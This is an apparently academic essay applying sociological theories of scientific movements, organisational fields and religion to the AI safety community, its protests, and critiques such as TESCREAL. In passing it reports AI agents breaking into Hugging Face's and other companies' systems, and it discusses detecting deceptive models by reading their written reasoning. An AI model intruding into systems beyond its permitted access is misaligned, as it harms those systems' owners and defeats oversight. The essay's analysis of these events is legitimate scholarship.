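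Much of this disagreement is about whom the field has to persuade. Leicht has in mind officials who will ask whether AI safety's experts are credible and whether public concern is real. A cautious report would help persuade them, while an angry crowd funded by the same donors would hurt. McCoy and Sherman have in mind voters, workers and customers, who will never read the report. Frickel and Gross's fourth proposition doesn't help much in choosing between these views, because neither audience is an intellectual field, and a message about unaccountable billionaires that might go badly at a meeting of computer scientists might still work very well with voters in Ohio.

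The audience doesn't explain all of it. Leicht accepts that public support matters and thinks it already exists, but he doubts that anyone can organise it without spoiling it. People could test this factual claim by comparing how legislators respond to campaigns with and without visible funders. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has also worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

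### OpenAI as an arena

Some sociologists have built theories that cover much more than scientific struggles. In *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (2011), Fligstein and McAdam argue that companies, governments and social movements are all made up of strategic action fields. A strategic action field is a social arena whose members take account of one another and share an understanding of what is at stake, who has power and what the rules are. An office can be a field within a division, which is itself a field within a firm.

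Incumbents are the members whom the rules favour. Challengers have less influence and usually conform, perhaps grudgingly, while they wait for a chance to change things. Many fields also have governance units, internal bodies that oversee compliance with the rules. Fligstein and McAdam expect these to protect the incumbents, whatever their official purpose.

Every field depends on neighbouring fields, and a crisis usually begins with a shock from one of them. Open conflict develops when somebody interprets the shock as a threat or an opportunity and gains the use of an organisation that can act on it. Somebody then breaks the accepted rules, and others respond in kind. The conflict lasts as long as people are uncertain about the rules, and ends in a settlement, which the state sometimes imposes.

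The OpenAI dismissals fit this account fairly well. If OpenAI is the field, its executives are the incumbents and its safety researchers are among the challengers. The shock was the Hugging Face break-in, which came from the company's own agents rather than a neighbouring field but brought in an outside organisation, METR. The researchers saw what followed as a threat to outside scrutiny, and the executives presumably saw it as a threat to their control of sensitive information. The executives could use the company's resources to act on their view, while the researchers, once dismissed, had only a letter.

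The two sides then disagreed about whether anyone had broken a rule. Fligstein and McAdam would expect this, because people in different positions interpret the same action differently. One person could see a message to METR as a duty, while another could see it as a breach. Korbak and colleagues addressed the letter to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI, including its Safety and Security Committee. If these bodies are governance units in Fligstein and McAdam's sense, the theory predicts that they will side with the executives.

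SIM theory leaves most of this out. Because it places industry outside the field, it doesn't account for managers who can suddenly start firing people for what was normal practice a month earlier.

The quarrel was partly about whether people will still be able to detect misbehaviour in AI systems by reading the reasoning that the systems write out before they answer, but Fligstein and McAdam's theory would apply in much the same way to a quarrel about anything else. The three researchers had earlier started a joint paper on this question with people from across the industry. The theory can describe such a coalition, but it can't explain what made the technical argument convincing to competitors, or why outsiders believe METR. Fligstein and McAdam do discuss framing and "social skill", the ability to understand other people and win their cooperation. But they don't distinguish an argument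 that convinces an expert from a slogan that pleases an investor, and that difference is crucial for a scientific movement. SIM theory at least covers where a movement publishes, how much prestige it has and how its ideas fit those of an existing field.

Their theory is also even easier to stretch than Frickel and Gross's. When every office is a field, nobody can fail to find one.

### A protest at a company's door

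In *Culture, Power, and Institutions* (2008), the American sociologists Elizabeth Armstrong and Mary Bernstein criticised the habit of treating social movements as groups that make demands on the state. They argued that power also lies in companies, churches, professions and schools, each of which has its own rules and ways of defining what is normal. Movements therefore challenge many institutions, and their members may work inside the ones they challenge. Armstrong and Bernstein called this approach multi-institutional politics. For example, gay activists campaigned for the American Psychiatric Association's 1973 decision to stop classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder, which mattered a great deal although it changed no law.

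On Armstrong and Bernstein's view, the protesters of March 2026 had reason to go to Anthropic, because it makes some of the decisions they cared about. On a state-centred view, they chose the wrong target, because Anthropic can't pass a law. Armstrong and Bernstein's view also makes sense of the choice of company. Anthropic's founders gave safety as its purpose, so protesters can accuse it of failing by its own standards, an accusation that would mean little to a company that had never made that promise.

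This approach also draws attention to who can put pressure on a particular institution. For a company, these people include customers, investors and staff. The protest's messages seem to have been meant at least partly for staff. One sign expressed the wish that the company's GPUs, the chips that run AI models, would "chip and shatter", a joke that few people outside the industry would get. But the protest took place on a Saturday, when most staff were probably at home.

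The protesters' demand shows a limit of looking beyond the state. They asked each chief executive to pause only if all the others did, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind. Somebody would have to verify that every company had stopped and deal with any that had not. Companies could try to arrange this among themselves, but governments are the obvious candidates for the job, so a protest aimed at a company soon leads back to the state.

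Armstrong and Bernstein's approach leaves more room for ideas than Fligstein and McAdam's, because it counts a change in meanings or classifications as a real goal. It doesn't, however, explain how a disputed technical claim becomes credible. It can explain why campaigners want Anthropic's engineers to see a new model as a danger instead of an achievement, but not which experiments would change the engineers' minds, or why they would trust one laboratory's results and ignore another's.

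### Two movements and the experts between them

Treating AI safety as two linked movements could keep the strengths of these theories. One movement does research and wants AI developers and computer scientists to accept its ideas. The other protests and lobbies, and wants companies to stop or governments to make them stop. SIM theory would then apply to the research movement, and theories of protest to the protest movement. Frickel and Gross left room for this when they distinguished SIMs with ties to social movements from those without.

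Some organisations do act as if they have a boundary to defend. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

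The boundary is hard to find in other places. Soares runs a research institute and speaks at protests. MATS, if Leicht is right, prepares people for both kinds of work. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed a petition were collectively pressuring their own employer, which is neither research nor street protest. If politicians and journalists see a single movement, the protesters' mistakes will damage the researchers even if the two groups carefully keep apart.

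Frickel's later work deals with people who cross this kind of boundary. He told Muehlhauser in 2014 that he was developing a companion to SIM theory about how experts become part of social movements. Frickel, Torcasso and Anderson (2015), in *The Organization of Expert Activism*, called this "shadow mobilization". Because experts who help a movement are often hard to see, they also devised a method for collecting systematic data on them. They compared experts in Louisiana's environmental justice movement, which opposes the unequal exposure of poor and minority communities to pollution, with experts in Washington State's alternative agriculture movement. They concluded that the experts' involvement was a strategic, collective response to accumulating risks. Brown University's *Scott Frickel* describes his next subjects, scientists around Boston who stay out of public debate but work behind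 the scenes of movements like these.

Nearly a decade later, Frickel, Porcelli and colleagues (2024) published *Embodied, embedded or both*, a study of scientists and other professionals in the Boston area's environmental and community development movements. Both training and employment helped predict which movement an expert joined. Businesses, law firms and universities also provided different routes into activism.

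In those movements, experts joined causes that extended well beyond their professions. In AI safety, by contrast, the experts and self-taught theorists mostly came first, and the protests grew out of their warnings. Some of them, like Soares, openly take part in the protests.

The concept is more useful inside the AI companies. An employee who explains a technical report to a campaign group, or helps a legislator's staff word a bill, may have strong reasons to keep quiet about it. The October dismissals probably strengthened those reasons. If so, protest attendance will understate how much support campaigners get from experts, most of all at the companies with the strictest rules.

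The Boston results suggest that people's employers are also likely to affect what kind of help they give. University researchers can testify under their own names, while company staff may be limited to internal petitions and private advice. A survey of volunteers and advisers at groups such as PauseAI could check this by asking about their training and current employer. It would have to guarantee anonymity, and company staff would still be the least likely to reply.

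## Comparison with religion: what the likeness shows

Some employees of AI companies, and some people who protest outside their offices, think AI may soon kill everyone. Observers often liken this belief, and the community around it, to a religion. They may mean that the belief resembles a prophecy of the end of the world, that the community provides meaning and ritual as a church does, or that its members defer to founders and their writings. Many also mean that the belief is therefore unfounded. Each of these four claims needs its own evidence, and the first three, even if true, wouldn't show that the belief is unfounded.

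### Who makes the comparison

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular science books about robots and AI with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found three elements in both: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and a transformation that lets people live there in purified bodies. His main examples, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, looked forward to people copying their minds into machines, but neither worked on AI safety.

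The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied people closer to the field, including users of LessWrong. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises her argument that anxiety underlies both the hope and the fear in apocalyptic visions of AI.

Academics who met the field as possible recruits offer a different kind of evidence. Naomi Saphra told Transformer that they used to be suspicious, as one would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". This is evidence of how the field's advocates came across, which matters for Proposition 4, but it is little evidence of why the advocates believed what they did.

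Essayists and insiders make the comparison too. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, traces the dream of escaping the body from Moravec and Kurzweil to their successors. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the post *ai as a psychosocial singularity* calls people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up "different denominations of the same religion", because both expect rapid, unprecedented change and think the time to act is now. But people can agree about a situation and disagree about what to do without sharing a religion, as when two doctors agree that a patient has cancer but disagree about surgery.

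### A prophecy of the end

Geraci's elements fit Moravec and Kurzweil much better than they fit AI safety.

| | Early apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | People are alienated in a corrupt world | Minds learn slowly and bodies die | Companies are building systems they may not be able to control |
| What is coming | God replaces this world with a perfect one | Machine intelligence spreads across the universe | Possibly extinction, possibly great benefits |
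| What happens to people | They receive purified bodies | They move their minds into machines | Members disagree |
| Whether people can prevent it | No | Hardly, because computing keeps improving | Yes, which is the reason for the field |

The last row shows the most important difference. A believer who expects God to end the world can prepare for it, whereas AI safety researchers want to stop the event they describe, as people who warned about nuclear war did. Geraci and Robinson note that "apocalypse" properly means a text about divine revelation, though people now use it for any end of the world, including ecological disaster. Many sober warnings are apocalyptic in this looser sense.

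AI safety does, however, descend partly from the movement Geraci had studied. New Statesman (2025) recounts how Yudkowsky learned of transhumanism from a book by Ed Regis and of the Singularity, the moment when machines surpass human intelligence, from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Geraci and Robinson list Vinge among that movement's minor contributors.

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, goes further, calling effective altruism a Trojan horse for transhumanism, a project "saturated with religious symbolism". Part of the evidence is a 2002 strategy document in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised colleagues that they would win more support by concentrating on safety and democratic values. Gleiberman argues that transhumanists then used warnings of catastrophe to promote the technologies they were warning about. This fairly describes some company leaders, but not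 Yudkowsky and Soares, who want development to stop.

The closest likeness to religious reasoning may be an argument about the number of future lives. In a 2003 paper that Gleiberman quotes, Nick Bostrom calculated that settling a large region of space one second sooner would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. He concluded that utilitarians should care even more about preventing extinction, which would lose all such lives at once. Anyone can reject his premises without denying a revelation. But with 10²⁹ lives at stake, reducing the risk by one part in a billion billion would still save 100 billion lives on average, and someone who accepts that calculation hardly needs evidence that the danger is likely. Blaise Pascal's wager has the same structure, since it holds that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God on even the slimmest chance.

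Many people in AI safety can make their case without counting lives in the distant future. If there is a 5% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss is 400 million lives. This version of the argument depends heavily on whether 5% is a reasonable estimate, which is a question about evidence.

### The critique by Gebru and Torres

The best-known critics who use the comparison are the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of ideas: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined it while Torres was curating a series on eugenics for the site.

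In a 2024 paper, which Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres ask why so many people want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task. They trace the motive to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability. They propose that researchers instead build systems for defined tasks, because they can test these properly.

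According to *Whose Safety?*, Gebru and Torres think the bundle resembles Christianity in pairing utopia with apocalypse, since a technology able to create paradise could also destroy humanity. The threat makes believers want to build the technology first rather than stop. This helps to explain why people who warned about extinction founded companies that build advanced AI.

But the label covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky would halt the most advanced AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Gebru and Torres also place in the bundle, wants to accelerate it. Yudkowsky is closer to Gebru and Torres than to Andreessen on whether anyone should now build AGI. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether we learn anything at all from the label. It may show where some ideas came from, but we can't use it to predict what a person who holds them will do about AI.

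Descent from eugenics is also weak evidence by itself. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who were committed eugenicists, developed much of the statistics that scientists use every day, including the methods used to detect racial bias in AI systems. Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument when they say that the attitudes persist, because that is a claim about the present. *Whose Safety?* reports that of 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences, only eight mentioned race and none made it central. But each paper was put into a single category, and research on discrimination was defined as ethics. The absence of safety papers centered on race is therefore partly a result of the definitions, since a paper mainly about racial discrimination would usually have counted as ethics rather than safety.

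### A community that fills a life

Good evidence supports the second claim for part of the field. Transformer reports that some researchers in effective altruist and rationalist circles live with, date and spend time online only with others in those circles. Rationalists in several cities hold a Secular Solstice each winter, with songs and speeches. Thousands of effective altruists have pledged at least 10% of their income to effective charities for the rest of their working lives, much like a tithe.

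Much of this is less unusual than it sounds. So many academics marry each other that universities have a name, the "two-body problem", for the difficulty couples have in finding jobs in the same place. Scientists have also long found meaning in their work. In a lecture in 1918, the sociologist Max Weber described science as a vocation, and *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work* (Hackett, Parker and colleagues, 2017) lists the "existential meaning" of research among the things that drive disciplines forward.

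AI safety is unusual in how many parts of a person's life can depend on the same few hundred people. A safety researcher in a shared house in Berkeley who loses faith in the movement's ideas might risk their home, friends and partner, while a chemist who loses faith in a theory will probably keep all three. But this claim shouldn't be extended to the many people who write safety papers and have no visible tie to the movement's organisations or shared houses.

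### Founders and texts

Transformer reports that prominent researchers often credit Yudkowsky's essays and his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* with bringing them into the field. Newcomers also read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A shared set of books, with shared jargon and a known author, looks like a canon.

A book can inspire people without having authority over them, as Darwin's work inspires biologists who freely correct it. One test of the founders' authority is whether AI safety researchers still do what they recommended. For years MIRI concentrated on mathematical theories of how an ideal agent would reason, but few safety papers at the main conferences are now on that subject. Even allowing for theoretical work that appears only on forums, many people seem to have adopted the founders' worry without their method.

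Devotion to a leader is also common in successful science. The ecologist C. S. "Buzz" Holling led the Resilience Alliance, a group that studied how linked natural and social systems cope with shocks. Parker (2025), in *Case Study and Methods*, calls Holling the group's "charismatic leader" and describes how he developed his own theory of group interaction and a set of emotional practices for creative work. The group became one of the main sources of theory in sustainability science, and its members' feelings about Holling are not evidence of whether its ecology was right.

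### From origin to falsity

The fourth claim is that people believe in AI risk for religious reasons, so the risk isn't real. This is a fallacy, because a belief can have a dubious origin and still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. The leftover radiation that astronomers detected in the 1960s persuaded most physicists that the universe had begun in a hot, dense state.

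Origins do matter in a more limited way, because they affect how much a person's belief counts as evidence. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that some claim about AI is true. The sceptic then learns that a member of a close community believes it, but that such members would have a 90% chance of believing it whether or not it was true. The member's belief is therefore no evidence, and the sceptic should stay at 10%. Now suppose an outsider also believes the claim, and would have a 60% chance of believing it if it were true and a 20% chance if it were false. This should raise the sceptic's estimate to 25%.

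The likeness to religion can be a reason not to count members' belief in a claim as evidence for it, but it isn't evidence against the claim. It also doesn't weaken the results of an experiment that other people can repeat. Someone who thinks the community is a cult should still look at the evidence that AI agents have broken into companies' systems.

The comparison applies to optimists as well. On the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, Geraci discusses the religious imagination of figures including Alan Turing, who did more than almost anyone to found computer science. Religious imagination doesn't discredit an idea, since it would then discredit most of computing too.

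### Telling conviction from dogma

Four habits would help show whether people in AI safety are open to changing their belief in response to evidence. There are examples of people showing each habit and of people lacking it.

**Stated probabilities.** In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, divided the argument for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six steps and gave each a probability. Multiplying them (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%) gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. A critic can dispute any of the six numbers and calculate how much the result changes. The numbers are still personal judgments, so their precision can mislead. By contrast, the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses no uncertainty.

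Forecasts that can be proved wrong are easier to find for technology than for disaster, because a prediction that AI will one day kill everyone has no date by which it must come true.

The Panacea Society, an English religious community, is an example of a group with a claim that nothing could count against. Its former headquarters hosted the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduced. From 1919 its members gathered in Bedford, which they believed was the site of the Garden of Eden. They urged England's bishops to come and open a sealed box of prophecies by Joanna Southcott, who had died in 1814. The bishops never came and the box is still shut, so nobody could find the prophecies mistaken. The last member died in 2012, still expecting Christ to return.

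AI safety has better tests available. Researchers can predict how often a model will deceive its users under set conditions, then measure how often it does. If the more dangerous behaviour still did not appear as models grew more capable, researchers ought to become less worried, and it would be useful if more of them wrote down by how much.

People in the field often dissent openly. David Krueger wrote on LessWrong itself that certain claims on the forum led established academics to place its users "at the peak of 'mount stupid'", meaning very confident and very ignorant. Researchers also abandon fashionable approaches, as when Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability.

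LessWrong's worst failure in this respect came in 2010. A user suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known it could exist and hadn't helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea, now known as Roko's basilisk, saying it had caused some readers psychological harm. The ban made the idea famous and stopped people from explaining on the forum why it was a bad argument. The ban was one decision about one odd idea, and critics of AI safety could still post.

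**Agreement from outside** is the hardest habit for members to arrange, because they can't supply it themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, spent most of his career in universities and at Google, well outside the rationalist community. *Whose Safety?* quotes him, disapprovingly, as saying that bias and discrimination are a less serious threat than machines replacing humans as the most intelligent beings. Gebru, who is just as far outside the community and knows the technology well, rejects that ranking. Hinton's agreement is some evidence for the community's view, but it is weaker evidence if the community's own arguments persuaded him than if he reached his view independently.

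### What the theory of movements can absorb

SIM theory can accommodate some of these likenesses. Frickel and Gross expected movements to appeal to people's sense of who they are and to tell stories about founders and forerunners. A newcomer encounters both kinds of framing when they learn to call themselves a rationalist and hear how Yudkowsky changed his mind about building AI.

Emotion was a larger gap in the theory. John Parker and Edward Hackett filled part of it in 2012 with a study of how emotions drive the growth of SIMs. Frickel described the study to Muehlhauser as "something quite new for the theory". Hackett and colleagues later argued more broadly that small, intense, "highly emotive" groups are the main source of scientific change, and that a movement needs emotional resources as well as money.

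They describe how this works in synthesis groups, which bring together about five to fifteen people from different disciplines and isolate them for several days. The shared excitement makes people less reluctant to work across disciplines. As trust grows, members can propose half-formed ideas and criticise them hard without giving offence. Such groups can do in days what takes others months or years. Over a longer period, a new research community also develops its own style of thinking, which may puzzle outsiders. So closeness can make even a secular group both more creative and harder for others to understand.

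This suggests a better explanation of Proposition 3. A retreat or a shared house may help a movement by giving members a place to explain their ideas, and also by creating strong feeling, which makes people willing to work on something their colleagues think is foolish. Parker (2025) argues in *Introduction* that network studies can't adequately capture such small-group interactions. If so, maps of co-authorship will miss much of what held early AI safety together.

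But members of a synthesis group go home after a few days, to employers and families who don't share the excitement. The theory explains much less about a commitment that determines where people live, whom they love and how much they give away. Frickel and Gross treated professional reputation as the main thing members risk. They wrote about how movements end, but not about what happens to people who can't easily leave.

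Close-knit groups can end well or terribly. The Resilience Alliance struggled as it changed from a close-knit group, and Parker (2025), in *Collapse*, recounts how members deliberately dissolved and reorganised it. A small group that newspapers call the Zizians broke with the rationalist community, and American authorities have linked people associated with the group to several killings. A few people can't represent a community of thousands, most of whom were horrified. Still, a theory that measures a movement by followers, prestige and stability leaves out the harm that some of its members suffered or did to others.

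### What a sociology of religion would predict

Some findings about religion would add nothing to the theory of scientific movements. For example, the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark reported in 1965 that people joined a small doomsday group largely through friendships with its members, which one would already expect from Proposition 3.

The effect of sacrifice is a more useful difference. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in 1994 that strict churches are strong partly because their demands drive away people who would enjoy the benefits without contributing. Proposition 2 makes success depend on resources, so one would expect a movement to do better when it asks less and pays more. On Iannaccone's view, well-paid company jobs could weaken AI safety by attracting people who care little about the cause. One could test this by seeing whether people who joined when the field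 was poor are more likely to stay when salaries fall than people who joined later. Early members may have been more worried to begin with, so the comparison would have to measure that too.

Respectability may also cause splits. In SIM theory, a movement that settles into a discipline has succeeded. Sociologists of religion have often found that when a strict sect grows comfortable, some members leave to restore its old strictness. They would therefore expect groups to break away from AI safety soon after it gains professorships and company departments. Theories of protest also predict that radicals will leave moderates, so a breakaway group would be better evidence of the likeness to religion if its members demanded a purer way of life than if they only wanted louder demonstrations.

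Failed predictions would give a sharper test. The Millerites, an American Christian movement, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, many left, but some reinterpreted the date, and the Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of that group. If AI hasn't caused a catastrophe by the dates some people now expect, a sociologist of religion would look for a core of members who explain the failure away and become more committed. SIM theory, which leaves out whether ideas are true, gives no reason to expect any particular change when those dates pass. A delay in the technology would be a good reason to move a forecast, so stronger evidence of a likeness to religion would come from people who moved the date without saying what they had got wrong.

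In 2010 Geraci argued that a society's religious environment influences how its people think about robots and whether they accept them. If the same is true of fears about AI, the last prediction is that AI safety should find readier audiences in countries where Christian ideas about the end of the world are familiar, even among people who don't believe them. Britain and the United States fit, but they also have the leading AI companies and most of the donors. A better test would compare countries with similar AI industries but different religious histories, using surveys that measure concern about extinction separately from concern about jobs and privacy.
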